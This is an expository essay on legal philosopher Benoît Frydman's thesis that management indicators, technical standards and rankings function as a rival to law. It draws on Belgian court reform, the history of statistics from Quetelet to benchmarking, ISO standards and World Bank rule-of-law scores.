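# Benoît Frydman on government by standards, indicators and rankings

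## Court management and the first statement of the thesis, to 2011

Benoît Frydman is a legal philosopher at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). He studies norms that direct people's conduct without being law, such as engineers' specifications, the figures managers use to judge their staff, and rankings of universities or states. He argues that such norms now perform much of the function of law and compete with it. He developed this argument in a study of court management written around 2010, after a Belgian minister promised to reform the courts without changing procedural law.

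A norm is any measure or model that others expect conduct to meet, whether or not it is law. A legal rule is a norm that an official source of law issues or recognises, such as a speed limit in a statute. A technical standard is a written specification for products, services or organisations, and compliance is usually voluntary. For example, in most countries no statute obliges a stationer to stock A4 paper, but printers and folders fit little else. An indicator is a figure that represents something one wants to monitor or control, such as the average wait in a hospital's emergency department. Benchmarking means setting a target based on an average, a past result or the best performer, as a supermarket chain does when it asks every branch to match the checkout speed of its fastest one. A ranking lists things in order of their score on an indicator, as a league table of schools does with exam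 results.

### Starting from cases

Frydman works at the Perelman Centre, which Henri Buch, Paul Foriers and Chaïm Perelman founded in 1967. According to ULB's *Perelman Center for legal philosophy*, its history is closely linked to the "Brussels school", a tradition that combined the observation of legal practice with Perelman's theory of argument. Perelman's generation studied how judges reason, and held that one cannot determine a rule's meaning without looking at the context in which it is applied.

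Frydman applies that idea beyond the courts. Chérot (2022), in *Le sens du Global Law*, quotes at length from an unpublished paper in which Frydman lists what pragmatic theories of law have in common. They treat rules as tools for influencing conduct. A rule's real meaning lies in its effects, so a researcher should look more at how people apply it than at who enacted it. It follows that well-formed state texts are not the only things that can be called rules. Norms come out of struggles between people pursuing their interests, and may not form a coherent system.

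The research starts from a problem or a dispute and defines its object only later. One of the centre's first cases was the Yahoo affair, in which a French court tried to stop an American website from offering Nazi memorabilia to users in France. The researcher then takes the position of a self-interested actor, the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know what will actually happen to him. Chérot (2019), in *Le droit en contexte global*, reports that the norms to collect at this stage include contracts, usages, the rules of private bodies and even indicators. Frydman (2014), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Global Law*, calls some of these norms "Unidentified Normative Objects".

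If a norm's effects are enough to bring it within the inquiry, the method provides no test of where law ends, and Chérot notes that Frydman leaves the question of criteria open. Frydman argues that the opposite policy is worse, because lawyers who refuse to look at a norm that lacks the label "legal" will miss a good part of what governs people.

### A reform that left the code alone

Frydman opens *Le management judiciaire comme alternative à la procédure* ("Court management as an alternative to procedure") with a speech given at his own law faculty. On 1 March 2010 the Belgian justice minister, Stefaan De Clerck, presented an ambitious plan to reorganise the courts. He told the lawyers in the room not to worry, because unlike earlier ministers he would not change one article of their codes of procedure. The reform was "purely managerial". He ended by saying that the government might fall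 before parliament voted, but that any successor would have to take up the plan. The government resigned the next month. The study apparently belongs to the collection edited by Jeuland and Frydman (2011), *Le nouveau management de la justice et l'indépendance des juges*, published by Dalloz in Paris.

Frydman thought the minister was right about the successors, and later events mostly support his view. In *L'introduction de logiques managériales au sein des cours et tribunaux*, Munungu (2019) finds that politicians of the left, centre and right, both French-speaking and Dutch-speaking, sponsored reforms of this kind. An act of 1 December 2013 redrew the judicial districts and made judges more mobile between courts. Another, of 18 February 2014, provided for courts to negotiate budgets and management contracts with the executive. Implementation was slower. In a 2023 address at the Cour de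 cassation, Belgium's highest ordinary court, the speaker described the 2014 act as a framework whose central tools, including management contracts and budgets, still needed further legislation to take effect.

De Clerck meant the promise about the code as reassurance, but it was the part that interested Frydman. A code of procedure sets out the steps judges and parties must take and what each side may demand of the other, while a manager's target sets how many cases a judge must finish and how fast. Such a target can change what happens in court without changing a word of the code.

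Private firms had developed the techniques since the Second World War. Earlier factory managers had divided manual work into simple tasks and watched the assembly line. The newer techniques were meant for supervising people who do complicated, varied work behind office doors, and for guaranteeing the quality of what they produced. From the 1980s, governments in the English-speaking world introduced these methods into public services as New Public Management. The first attempts to apply them to courts went badly. By Frydman's account, a United States statute of 1990 meant to cut the delay and cost of federal civil trials had no practical effect, because judges saw it as interference by the other branches of government. In Quebec, researchers reportedly worked in secret on the first studies of how judges spent their time, so as not to upset the judges.

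Court management reached western Europe indirectly. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Council of Europe helped the formerly communist states to build independent and accessible courts, and drew up a model of what such courts should look like. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, known by its French initials CEPEJ, put the model into operation. The European Union adopted almost all of it and imposed it on states that wanted to join. Officials then used it, Frydman writes, to assess the courts of the western states that had inspired it. Local scandals also helped court management to spread. In Belgium, Marc Dutroux, notorious for abducting and murdering children, escaped briefly in 1998. His escape brought down two ministers, one of them De Clerck, and led to a constitutional reform that created a High Council of Justice.

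### Indicators, benchmarks and audits

Frydman singles out three management instruments because each depends on the one before it. Experts first break a job down as completely as they can into tasks and characteristics, then choose figures, called indicators, to represent them. Together, the indicators make up the dashboard that managers steer by. Quality in this sense is always measurable because it is a position on a scale. Some courts, including the commercial courts of Pontoise and Toulouse, have even had their procedures certified against ISO 9001, a technical standard for quality management.

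Computers then record the data systematically, and the records yield averages. The second instrument, benchmarking, uses these averages. Frydman claims that once managers can compare each judge or court with the average, it turns from a statistic into a norm, and they can then decide what it ought to be next year and the year after.

Suppose three courts take 8, 10 and 15 months to deal with a case, an average of 11. The ministry asks the slowest court to come down to the average, and it does. The average falls to 9.7, so the court that takes 10 months is now slower than average, though its own speed has not changed. If both slower courts then reach 9.7 months, the average drops to 9.1 and both are behind again. As long as the courts differ at all, at least one must be slower than the average, so the target keeps moving towards the fastest court. No one has decided that 8 months is the right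 length for a case, or asked whether the slowest court was hearing building disputes that depend on experts' reports while the fastest was collecting unpaid bills.

The target drifts only because the ministry chooses to recalculate it. If the ministry fixed it at 11 months, all three courts would meet it after the first round. Frydman writes that averages tend "naturally" to turn into norms, but this understates the role of choice, since somebody has to recalculate the figure, circulate it and attach consequences to it.

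The third instrument, the audit or evaluation, attaches consequences to results. Inside an organisation, it is usually a regular interview in which a superior compares each person's results with the targets and offers coaching to those who fall short. People who meet their targets are rewarded with bonuses and promotions, while those who don't may face a transfer, a warning or worse. In France, judges' pay includes bonuses. Most people adjust their behaviour before the interview, which gives the system much of its force.

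Belgium has since built something close to the first two steps. Munungu describes a programme that treats judicial decisions as "products", sets a uniform process for making them, and calculates the average time a judge should need for each type. Its designers intended the results to influence negotiations over how many judges each court gets.

### What happens to the people measured

Frydman expects three reactions wherever such tools arrive: hostility, withdrawal and circumvention. The evidence for them is uneven.

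Judges' hostility to court management is well documented, including by management writers themselves. The American judges of the 1990s are one example, and Dutch judges are a later one. Holvast and Doornbos (2015) report in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty within the Judiciary* that about 700 of 2,500 judges in the Netherlands signed a manifesto objecting to the organisation of the judiciary and the pressure to deliver output. In *Controlling the Courts*, Visser, Dikkers and Schouteten (2019) used a large survey of Dutch judges and found a "mismatch" between the management controls and the judges' experience of their work.

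Frydman's claim about withdrawal is more conjectural. He says that some people resign, often the most independent minds, and that many more stay but stop caring. In his account, judges, doctors and teachers who regarded their work as a mission conclude that nobody trusts them any longer, and give exactly what the targets require. This is plausible, but he puts it in the conditional and cites no study. The Dutch evidence gives him little support, since the judges who protested also said they were highly committed to their work, though this was their own description, given during a dispute.

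He uses "circumvention" to mean gaming, in which people work on the figure and neglect the thing it represents. His example is the h-index, which scores researchers by how often others cite their articles (an h-index of 20 means 20 articles with at least 20 citations each). Frydman says that it has produced networks of authors who systematically cite one another, and campaigns for seats on the editorial boards of journals. He gives no source for this and no example of a judge doing anything similar. But if the ministry in the invented example counts only finished cases, the 10-month court could improve its average by taking the easy files first and putting off the hard ones.

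He also suspects a slower change in what people consider good work. In his account, large international law firms now drop unprofitable clients and sell standardised services because their performance measures reward it. He suggests only as a possibility that management is changing the ethics of work in general.

Judges raise a further difficulty because their office rests on independent judgment. Frydman worries first about hierarchy. The president of a court used to be first among equals, but management turns the president into a superior with targets to meet and growing power over colleagues' careers. He illustrates this with BNP Paribas's takeover of the Belgian bank Fortis. During the takeover, the president of a court of appeal consulted a president at the Cour de cassation about a procedural question that might later come before the Cour de cassation, and later did. The contact is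 on record because the High Council of Justice investigated the affair. The link to management is Frydman's own inference, and it is weak because nothing in the episode as he tells it involved a target or an indicator.

The argument about reversal rates is better. Frydman reports that several systems measure the quality of judges' decisions by how often parties appeal and how often a higher court overturns them, citing the French Conseil d'État's supervision of administrative judges. A high rate may mean that a judge is a poor lawyer, or that the judge departs from settled case law for good reasons, which is partly how case law develops. If reversals count against a judge's career, the safe course is to repeat what the higher court said last time. The practice is documented, but Frydman has no figures to support his prediction of conformism.

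His last worry is about who decides what counts as a good judgment. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing within a "reasonable time", and Frydman says that the European Court of Human Rights has referred to CEPEJ indicators in several judgments when deciding whether a case took too long. If so, figures compiled to compare court systems have begun to influence the meaning of a legal right. However, he names none of the judgments and takes the point from a chapter by another jurist, N. Fricero. A court may also mention a statistic as background without basing its decision on it, and only the reasoning in each judgment could show whether it did.

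Reformers reply that they reorganise the structures around judges and leave the deciding of cases alone. Annemie Turtelboom, the minister behind the 2014 act, maintained that it strengthened the separation of powers because courts would manage themselves. Munungu, whose doctoral committee included Frydman, denies that organisation can be completely separated from judgment, and concludes that some of the tools need revision to respect judicial independence. The workload averages show why the two are hard to separate, since the time a judge may spend on a file is a staffing question but also limits how much of the file the judge can read.

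### Management as "counter-law"

Frydman concludes from these materials that management could be a "functional equivalent" of law, a claim that extends well beyond the courts. The term comes from comparative law, where scholars comparing countries with different legal forms identify what a rule does at home and look abroad for whatever does the same job. Frydman extends it to equivalents outside law. A target backed by interviews and bonuses can direct a judge's conduct as a rule of procedure does. The equivalence is partial, because a litigant can invoke a rule of procedure before a court but usually has no such recourse against a target. This difference is close to the centre of Frydman's complaint. He objects that managers appeal to efficiency, a claim he thinks still needs serious checking, and pay little attention to liberty, equality or solidarity, while their norms multiply alongside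 the procedures of the constitutional state and largely beyond democratic control.

Frydman takes a second term, "counter-law", from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault used it for the disciplines of the barracks, the school and the workshop, which set up unequal relations of surveillance beneath a legal order that declares everyone equal. He rejected the view that they were an "infra-law" that merely extended law into the details of life. Applying the term to technical and management norms is Frydman's own step, because Foucault died in 1984, before New Public Management became dominant. It is a stronger claim than functional equivalence, since a counter-law works against the law it accompanies rather than just doing the same job alongside it. This is why courts matter so much to Frydman, as management norms would take hold there inside the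 institution that enforces legal rules.

He did not think the outcome was settled. He uses "perhaps" and "could" throughout the study, and in the 2011 preface to the third edition of *Le sens des lois*, his history of legal interpretation, he judged that it was too early to add a chapter on the managerial model but high time to start work on one.

Frydman's practical advice is more definite. He wants lawyers to go through the indicators one at a time, asking how the data were produced, what values the dashboard reflects, which measures are useful and which are incompatible with the constitutional position of judges. He does not tell defenders of judicial independence to stop fighting management as a political programme, but he doubts that this will be enough, because the reforms look technical, efficiency is a popular cause, and governing parties of left and right agree on it. French academics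 who had recently campaigned against a law on the management of universities won only mixed results, and the public easily took them, wrongly in his view, for tired and grumbling defenders of privilege. He expected supporters of management to agree to examine the indicators, but thought he would have to persuade its opponents.

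## The history from Hume to benchmarking

Frydman's advice to examine indicators one at a time faces an objection from the people who compile them. They hold that indicators are factual descriptions, not orders, so critics should ask only whether an indicator is accurate. In *From accuracy to accountability*, Frydman (2018) accepts that those who say that indicators govern must prove it. He replies with two histories, one of statistics as an instrument of the state and the other of marks, timings and targets as they spread from the school to the factory and then the office.

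### The line between "is" and "ought"

The objection depends on separating facts from norms, and philosophers usually trace that separation to David Hume. This is why *Gouverner par les standards et les indicateurs* (2014), which Frydman and Van Waeyenberge edited, has the subtitle "De Hume aux rankings". In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740), Hume remarked that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. He thought the change "of the last consequence", because "ought" expresses a new relation, and he asked for a reason why it should follow from statements of a different kind. For example, a hospital director cannot conclude what to do from the mere fact that emergency patients wait four hours. The director needs a further premise, such as that these patients should wait less even if the hospital has to take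 nurses from another ward.

Later writers shortened this to "Hume's law", that no "ought" follows from an "is". Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that philosophers still disagree about what the passage means. Frydman uses the short version. In his account, which borrows from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, modern thinkers assign things to science and people to politics, and forbid anyone to cross between them. Compilers of indicators claim to be on the side of science. Hume's own wording suits Frydman's argument better, because Hume asked authors to notice and justify the step from "is" to "ought". Officials who publish a league table of hospitals and expect the lowest-ranked one to improve have taken that step, often without giving a reason.

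The separation has had strong defenders. Émile Durkheim and Max Weber, who helped to make sociology an academic discipline, wanted sociologists to observe society without taking sides, and treated value judgments as matters of preference. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen drew a similar line around legal theory, in reaction to lawyers who wanted to make law an applied social science. Frydman presents all three mainly as opponents of a more practical tradition, but the separation also helps statisticians defend their independence. In *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?* (2012), the historian of statistics Alain Desrosières, who worked at the French statistical office, recalls a 2007 dispute over unemployment figures. Statisticians fought the flagrant manipulation of the employment agency's files because it offended their professional belief in independence, and the statistical office's director lost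 the job over the affair. They would have had less ground to object if they had believed that every figure is an instrument of government.

### Statistics as a science of government

Frydman contrasts Durkheim and Weber with an older project of governing society through science. Officials of the old European monarchies practised cameralism, the study of how to administer a state. In the eighteenth century the German jurist and economist Gottfried Achenwall probably coined the word *Statistik* from *statista*, the Italian for a statesman. *Statistik* meant the knowledge needed to run a state, which rulers wanted because they hoped to increase their population and its output.

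The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham added indirect legislation, his term for ways of steering people without commanding them. He counted public opinion among these, and some scholars would add his panopticon, a prison in which an unseen inspector may be watching any inmate at any time. Auguste Comte, the founder of French sociology, hoped the discipline would replace the arguments of politicians and jurists with the methods of mathematicians and engineers. Frydman's own predecessors, the engineers and lawyers who worked together at the Solvay Institute for Sociology in Brussels, called themselves Comte's disciples.

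Frydman finds the first use of a measurement as a model in the "average man", which the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet introduced in 1835. Astronomers who measure a star's position several times get slightly different results. They take the average as the best estimate of the true position and treat the differences as errors. Quetelet reasoned about people in the same way, treating a population's average weight as its true value and individuals as deviations from it. The analogy is poor because repeated observations of a star measure a single position, while there is no single true weight that different people's weights approximate.

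According to Frydman, Quetelet meant the average as a norm from the outset and saw those who deviated from it as errors to be corrected. The historian Theodore Porter supports the first claim in *Life on the Bell Curve* (Fleming and Porter, 2004). The Belgian revolution of 1830 had threatened Quetelet's scientific plans, and he valued the average for its stability. He also took from Aristotle the idea that virtue lies between two extremes. Quetelet wrote that if the average man were fully determined, one might consider him the type of perfection, and any departure from his proportions deformity or disease.

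The second half needs qualifying, because Quetelet also warned that general laws fit individuals imperfectly. He thought a doctor would do best to compare a patient with the same patient in good health, but he had to fall back on the average man because few people keep a record of their own healthy state. He aimed his political programme at legislators. As Porter describes it, a government would try out a law, or open schools to children who had none, watch what happened to crime or illegitimate births, and then adjust the law. The score was for a whole society, and Quetelet saw the individual criminal as little more than the agent who carried out what social conditions had prepared.

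Half a century later the English scientist Francis Galton adopted Quetelet's bell-shaped curve but reversed his conclusion. He considered the average mediocre, placed "genius" at one end of the curve, and proposed to shift the population towards that end by selective breeding, which he called eugenics. Frydman rightly places both men in one tradition of using statistics for reform. But they drew opposite norms from the same kind of curve, which suggests that neither found his norm in the data.

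Governments meanwhile found everyday uses for such figures. Reformers used crime statistics to single out "dangerous classes", and later to direct preventive measures at groups they thought likely to offend. As the welfare state grew, officials set goals with social indicators and used them to judge results. The American philosopher John Dewey supplied a theory for this approach. In his account, a public notices a problem, investigates its causes and assigns an agency to act on the findings. The effects of that action become the subject of the next investigation. Because Dewey saw knowledge and action as stages of one process, he rejected a strict separation of fact and value. Frydman's example is the economist Simon Kuznets, who in 1934, during the Great Depression, estimated the national income of the United States for 1929 to 1932. Frydman credits him with creating gross domestic product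 (GDP) as a tool for dealing with economic stagnation.

After 1945 the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the World Bank took up these tools, and donors used them to direct development aid. Frydman adds that international organisations had a particular reason to rely on indicators, because most could not legislate and many could not even take binding decisions.

Frydman cites Desrosières's histories to support this account, but Desrosières sees a break between older official statistics and the indicators of New Public Management. In his 2012 article he argues that official statistics used to affect people mainly as groups. When unions and employers negotiated wages using a consumer price index, for instance, the index affected the whole working class at once. The newer indicators affect the particular people and offices they measure, who then adjust their behaviour to the figure.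 He finds an earlier and more brutal case in the Soviet Union. In the 1920s its statisticians ran random sample surveys of how households lived, but after 1930 accounting for Stalin's plan replaced these surveys, and the regime shot several statisticians. Western observers later considered Soviet figures unreliable because they were used both to set the plan and to report on its success.

Not everyone finds the break so clear. Leclerc (2014), in *Statistiques et normes*, discusses the economist Robert Salais's similar contrast between "classic" and managerial uses of statistics, and has trouble saying when one gave way to the other. He points out that national accounts and GDP were already obscure to ordinary citizens, who probably had no more say in designing them than they have in designing a dashboard. Desrosières himself seems to have moved in this direction, since a review of his *Prouver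 et gouverner* (2014) credits him with showing that performance indicators and rankings have shaped statistics throughout its history. The date of the break may matter less than who has to answer for a figure. Nobody's salary depended on Kuznets's estimate of national income, and Frydman needs his other history to explain how scores came to have consequences for individuals.

### Marks, timings and targets

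That history begins with the disciplines that Foucault described. Frydman thinks schools contributed more to it than the other institutions that practised these disciplines. School grading already includes most of what a modern manager does with indicators. Teachers mark each piece of work, combine the marks into a grade, and compare it with the pupil's earlier grades and with those of the rest of the class. The result determines who moves up, which stream each pupil enters and who receives a diploma.

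Factories applied the method to paid work. In a 1903 paper and a 1911 book, the American engineer Frederick Taylor set out what he called scientific management. An engineer divided a job into simple motions, timed each one, removed those that added nothing, and trained workers to perform the rest. Managers could then compare workers, teams and whole firms, and they tied wages to output. At first this mainly affected production-line workers.

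Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell's laboratory, shifted attention from the worker's speed to the product's quality. His statistical quality control, published in 1931, compares a process with its own past results. It rests on the fact that no process gives exactly the same result twice. Suppose a machine fills bottles with 500 millilitres on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of 2 millilitres. Shewhart's customary limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at 494 and 506 millilitres. The operator leaves the machine alone after a bottle of 503, because variation of that size is normal for it, but looks for a cause after one of 509.

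W. Edwards Deming championed these methods and took them to Japan after the Second World War, where Toyota became the model of production organised around quality. Frydman traces a continuous line from Shewhart and Deming to benchmarking and the ranking of staff, but Deming would have objected to such ranking. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he told managers to get rid of numerical quotas and annual merit ratings. He thought most faults came from the system, which workers could not change, so scoring them individually was unfair and harmful.

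They did take a new definition of quality from the quality movement, as conformity to the client's requirements. A cheap hotel that reliably provides the clean room and early breakfast its guests expect meets this definition, but a grand one that loses bookings does not. A booking may be lost because of the software, the training or the person at the desk, so managers who want no defects have to examine every step in every department. Frydman argues that this is how measurement spread from the factory floor to the office. He refers to his own opening chapter in the 2014 volume for this part of the history.

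The resulting figures appear on the manager's dashboard. Frydman distinguishes these data from the objective that managers set, which is a norm. Managers present the data as a piece of reality, though someone has already produced them by defining an indicator.

Benchmarking provides the objective. Bruno and Didier (2013), in *A lire : l'introduction de "Benchmarking*, trace the word to the mark that surveyors cut in stone to fix their measuring equipment. Robert Camp, a Xerox engineer and manager, popularised its business meaning in a 1989 book. Firms usually take the market leader as their model, but an average can also serve. Managers therefore have to decide whether to aim for the average or the best, the question that divided Quetelet and Galton. Publishing a ranking adds pride or shame to the incentives of bonuses and promotions. Frydman observes that people under such pressure largely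 supervise themselves, which makes the method cheap. Governments then brought benchmarking into public services, including the courts, while management norms merged with ISO's technical standards.

Bruno and Didier explain why it is hard to opt out even though, ideally, no law or physical force obliges anyone to take part. A team member who expresses doubts or asks for time to think may lower the team's results, so scepticism looks selfish.

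### From the number to the norm

A figure alone does not provide a norm, because nobody can tell from it which way it ought to move. For example, France's national police and gendarmerie, which are both responsible for road safety, both chose the share of positive breath tests as an indicator. The police wanted the share to rise and the gendarmerie wanted it to fall. Desrosières, who reports the case, says that each choice has its logic. Presumably a rising share could mean that officers are stopping the right drivers, and a falling one that fewer people drink before driving.

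The compilers are therefore right that a bare figure contains no "ought". The "ought" comes from a separate decision to adopt a target, as Frydman's remark about dashboards implies. But this defence covers less than the compilers suppose, because a ranking expresses a judgment even when its publisher sets no target. Anyone ranking the two forces by their breath tests would first have to decide whether a high share was good or bad.

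Other judgments come earlier, when people decide what to count. Desrosières divides quantification into agreeing on conventions and then measuring by them. In the European Union's employment strategy, for instance, governments chose the employment rate as an indicator and set a goal of 70 per cent. They left statisticians to settle the "details", such as the exact definition of the rate, which partly determined each country's score. Such a definition affects which countries later appear to have failed, even though it does not prescribe any action.

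Frydman also asks a different question from Hume, who asked what follows from what in an argument. Frydman claims that indicators change what people do, and they can do so without any valid inference. Desrosières quotes a scene from the journalist Florence Aubenas's book about life among the unemployed, in which an adviser at the French employment agency admits that staff have instructions to improve the figures. They call a group of jobseekers to a meeting, knowing that some will not come, and strike the absentees off the register. The absentees can sign up again, but the unemployment figure falls for a few days. Staff would have no reason to do this if indicators only informed people. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

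Even so, this history does not justify judging a tool by its origins. "Benchmark" began as a surveyor's term, but banks now use it for comparing their branches. A tool can also come to serve different interests. Many French statisticians saw official figures as a weapon the weak could use to expose privilege and unjust policies. Yet when one of them asked for signatures in defence of public statistics at a union demonstration in 2009, marchers told her that her statistics served only to control them. Both views may have been right about different figures, and we cannot learn from the history of statistics which view fits a particular figure.

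Frydman is not quite consistent about what his two histories show. He says they provide evidence that management by indicators is a form of political government, but he also concedes that the effects of each indicator must still be shown separately. The concession is the sounder position. The histories do refute the idea that indicators are by nature mere descriptions, since people designed many of them to steer others. They also give an investigator reason to look for the target and the reward as well as the figure. The managerial history supports the thesis more strongly, because it shows how scores were used to decide individuals' pay and careers, while the history of the state mostly concerns populations.

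Bruno and Didier studied how French police forces, hospitals and universities use figures. A review of their book in La Vie des idées (2016) describes police chiefs who appear before the prefect, the state's local representative, to be assessed on several dozen indicators, including the number of thefts, the share of cases solved and the number of preventive operations. The practice has produced many distortions and perverse effects, yet it seems firmly established. Private employers have met more resistance. Bruno and Didier mention a September 2012 court case that the savings bank Caisse d'Épargne Rhône-Alpes lost because it had set its employees in competition with one another through a benchmark that determined their bonuses.

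## The 2014 volume and the dispute over whether law is being displaced

Frydman's court study dealt with one institution. *Gouverner par les standards et les indicateurs* (Brussels, Bruylant), which he edited with Van Waeyenberge, extended the inquiry to product standards, accounting rules and development aid. Management scholars were also studying the subject. Éric Pezet of Nanterre co-edited a collection on legal and managerial norms in 2014, then discussed Frydman and Van Waeyenberge's volume in *Note sur le livre dirigé par Benoît Frydman et Arnaud van Waeyenbergen* (2015).

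Frydman's opening chapter, "Prendre les standards et les indicateurs au sérieux", is about sixty pages long. Its title echoes *Taking Rights Seriously*, by the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who criticised the idea that one can recognise law by its pedigree. Frydman argues that management norms have merged with technical standards, and that norms which once filled in the details of legal rules now steer law itself.

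### From bolts to social responsibility

Frydman summarises the first claim in his later article on indicators. Technical standards once defined the materials, technologies and calibration of industrial products. Standards bodies then began setting standards for the organisations that make the products. ISO's 9000 series deals with quality, its 14000 series with the environment and ISO 26000 with social responsibility.

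Under ISO 9001, which some French commercial courts adopted, an organisation sets its own quality objectives, documents its processes, measures the results and corrects what went wrong, and an outside auditor checks that it does so. The standard does not set a required level of quality, whereas a standard for a bolt fixes a diameter and thread that anyone with a gauge can check. Managers run much the same cycle of indicator, target and audit inside a firm, but ISO 9001 also leads to a certificate. A large manufacturer can demand this certificate from its suppliers, and so extend a way of managing staff to companies it does not own.

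The claim fits ISO 26000 less well. ISO offers that document as guidance and considers it unsuitable for certification, so a company cannot fail an ISO 26000 audit. Frydman is still right on the narrower point that standards bodies now issue social norms as technical standards. ISO 26000 covers human rights and labour practices, on which parliaments also legislate.

### Which norms steer law

The second claim comes from a sentence on page 51 of the chapter, quoted by the Brussels legal theorist François Ost in *De l’internormativité à la concurrence des normativités* (2018). Frydman writes that management norms were long the auxiliaries of legal rules, and that everything now happens "as if" they were becoming instruments for steering law. In the older arrangement, a statute requires lifts to be safe and leaves the thickness of the cable to engineers. In the newer one, a government changes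 its statutes to improve its score on an indicator. The "as if" limits Frydman's claim to how things appear.

Ost lists Frydman's examples, which support the claim to different degrees. The first is the European Union's limit on public deficits, 3 per cent of GDP. States that exceed it risk sanctions, and Ost adds that some have made it a constitutional rule. (The constitutional rules usually limit a deficit calculated in another way.) This management norm steers other law, because parliaments must draft their budgets with it in mind. But it is a weak example of law losing ground to something else, since governments have enacted it as law in a protocol to the EU treaties.

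University rankings, which nobody has enacted as law, influence how universities use the freedom that legal rules leave them, such as in deciding whom to hire and where to publish. They work alongside the law, and could replace it where a ministry used to set priorities by regulation. Showing that rankings steer law would require an example of a government that rewrote its university statute to improve its universities' positions. Court indicators likewise influence judges without changing the text of legal rules.

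Credit ratings can influence a state's laws from outside. Private agencies grade a state's ability to repay its debts, and a lower grade can mean higher interest. A government that fears a downgrade may ask parliament to amend the law on pensions or taxes. Parliament still votes on the amendment, but the agency's criteria have influenced what the government proposes.

Ost finds scores for the rule of law more troubling. In his account, bodies that represent business interests grade whole legal systems so that investors can go "law shopping", choosing the country whose law suits them. These scores fit Frydman's sentence best, because their compilers grade law itself. No management norm has simply replaced a legal rule in any of the five cases, so the examples support the word "steering" better than "displacement".

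### Who writes technical standards

In his own chapter, Van Waeyenberge asks whether the standards used in the European Union form a system or a jumble. Three kinds of organisation write them. ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its catalogue grew from 3,443 standards at the end of 1977 to 21,133 at the end of 2013. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is a similar association for Europe, although Ost calls it a European agency. The third kind is the private consortium, an alliance of firms that want their products to work together. Ruwet, in *Pour en finir avec la confusion entre normes et standards*, explains that consortia work quickly because they have few members and those members share an interest. Many consortia are temporary, which makes them hard to count.

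According to Ost's report of the chapter, two philosophies compete. One camp wants standards only where differences between products obstruct the market, and prefers public or at least independent bodies to write them. The other, based in the consortia, wants standards in every sector and trusts market operators more than the general principles of jurists. In practice the two mix. The EU could not get its member states to agree on a directive about company accounts, so it made the International Financial Reporting Standards compulsory, mainly for listed groups. A private board writes these standards, so the EU gained rules that the profession was ready to apply but gave up most of its control over their content. It has tried to compensate by regulating the process. In 2008 the European Commission asked for open, inclusive, transparent and consensus-based standard-setting.

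Firms can also choose among standards, which Van Waeyenberge calls "standard shopping". They compare technical fit, price and how many others already use each one. A large firm can also choose where to have its standard written, as Ruwet shows with the dispute over office documents. In 2006 ISO published a standard for an open document format, which threatened the dominance of Microsoft's closed one. Microsoft opened its format and took it to ECMA, a computer industry consortium, which issued it as a standard. The format then went to ISO for recognition. ISO's members rejected it in September 2007 but accepted it in 2008, so ISO had two standards for the same thing. Critics objected that ISO's procedure is meant to select the best solution.

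A firm harmed by a standard has had little chance of getting a court to annul it, because actions for annulment target the acts of public authorities and standards are written by private parties. Van Waeyenberge concluded in 2014 that the EU's reliance on standards undermines several of its constitutional principles, above all the right to effective judicial protection.

The argument that standards are voluntary is weak in EU product law. Under the "new approach" of the 1980s, legislation states the essential requirements, for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. A machine that follows such a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements. A manufacturer who does not follow the standard must prove compliance in some other way, which is usually slower and more expensive.

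Van Waeyenberge's complaint about the courts has since lost some of its force. *La normalisation technique en Europe. L'Empire (du droit) contre-attaque* ("the empire of law strikes back") (Van Waeyenberge 2018) discusses judgments, including *James Elliott*, that bear on whether courts can review these standards. Davies and Van Waeyenberge (2024) go further and treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. This changes the legal position of standards that the Commission requests to support legislation, but does little for someone who objects to an ordinary ISO or consortium standard.

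### Turning the rule of law into a score

Another chapter, by David Restrepo Amariles, describes how the World Bank converts the rule of law, a legal ideal, into a number. The Bank first valued the rule of law as a means to economic reform, and later made it a goal of development in its own right. Ost considers this change progress. But a development bank that adopts a goal wants to measure how close each country is to reaching it.

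Jurists usually take the rule of law to mean that officials must obey the law too, that rules are public and general, and that anyone can get a fair hearing before an independent judge. The compilers have to select features of this ideal that they can score. According to Ost, the Bank has focused mainly on the protection of private property, including intellectual property. The compilers then collect data on the chosen features, combine them into one figure per country, and compare the figures across countries and years. Once the countries are ranked, the better performers become the benchmark for the rest.

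Restrepo Amariles finds faults in several of these steps. Much of the data records how people perceive a legal system. A business executive may know how long it takes to recover a debt but not how the police treat suspects. Some respondents will repeat a country's reputation, which earlier rankings may have helped to form.

Aggregation causes a different problem. Suppose country A scores 80 out of 100 for protecting property and 40 for fair criminal trials, while country B scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both get 60. If the compilers give property twice the weight of trials, A rises to about 67 and B falls to about 53, although neither country's courts have changed. A reader who sees only the totals will not notice that the compilers treated property as more important than fair trials.

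Restrepo Amariles also objects that nobody debated the choice of indicators. Few politicians will speak against "the rule of law", so choices made under that label are less likely to be challenged. Ost mentions a ranking with different priorities, the Global Rights Index, in which the International Trade Union Confederation grades countries on workers' rights. A government could do well in one ranking and badly in the other, even though both measure something about its law.

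Restrepo Amariles concludes that the indicators allow the Bank to advance its own conception of law. He has good grounds for saying that they contain such a conception, but faults of measurement cannot show whether governments act on it, since a government may ignore or follow a flawed indicator. His doctoral thesis (Restrepo Amariles 2014), which Frydman co-supervised, starts from the premise that "what we measure affects what we do". The best-known evidence for this premise concerns a different World Bank product, the Doing Business ranking.

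### Ost's three models

Ost, who worked with Frydman on a research project about competing norms, accepts most of this evidence. He starts from "internormativity", a term the French sociologist of law Jean Carbonnier coined in the 1970s for law's capacity to adopt norms from religion, morality or economics. Carbonnier assumed that law did the adopting. Ost observes that other systems now adopt and reshape legal norms too, and he considers three ways law and its rivals might be related.

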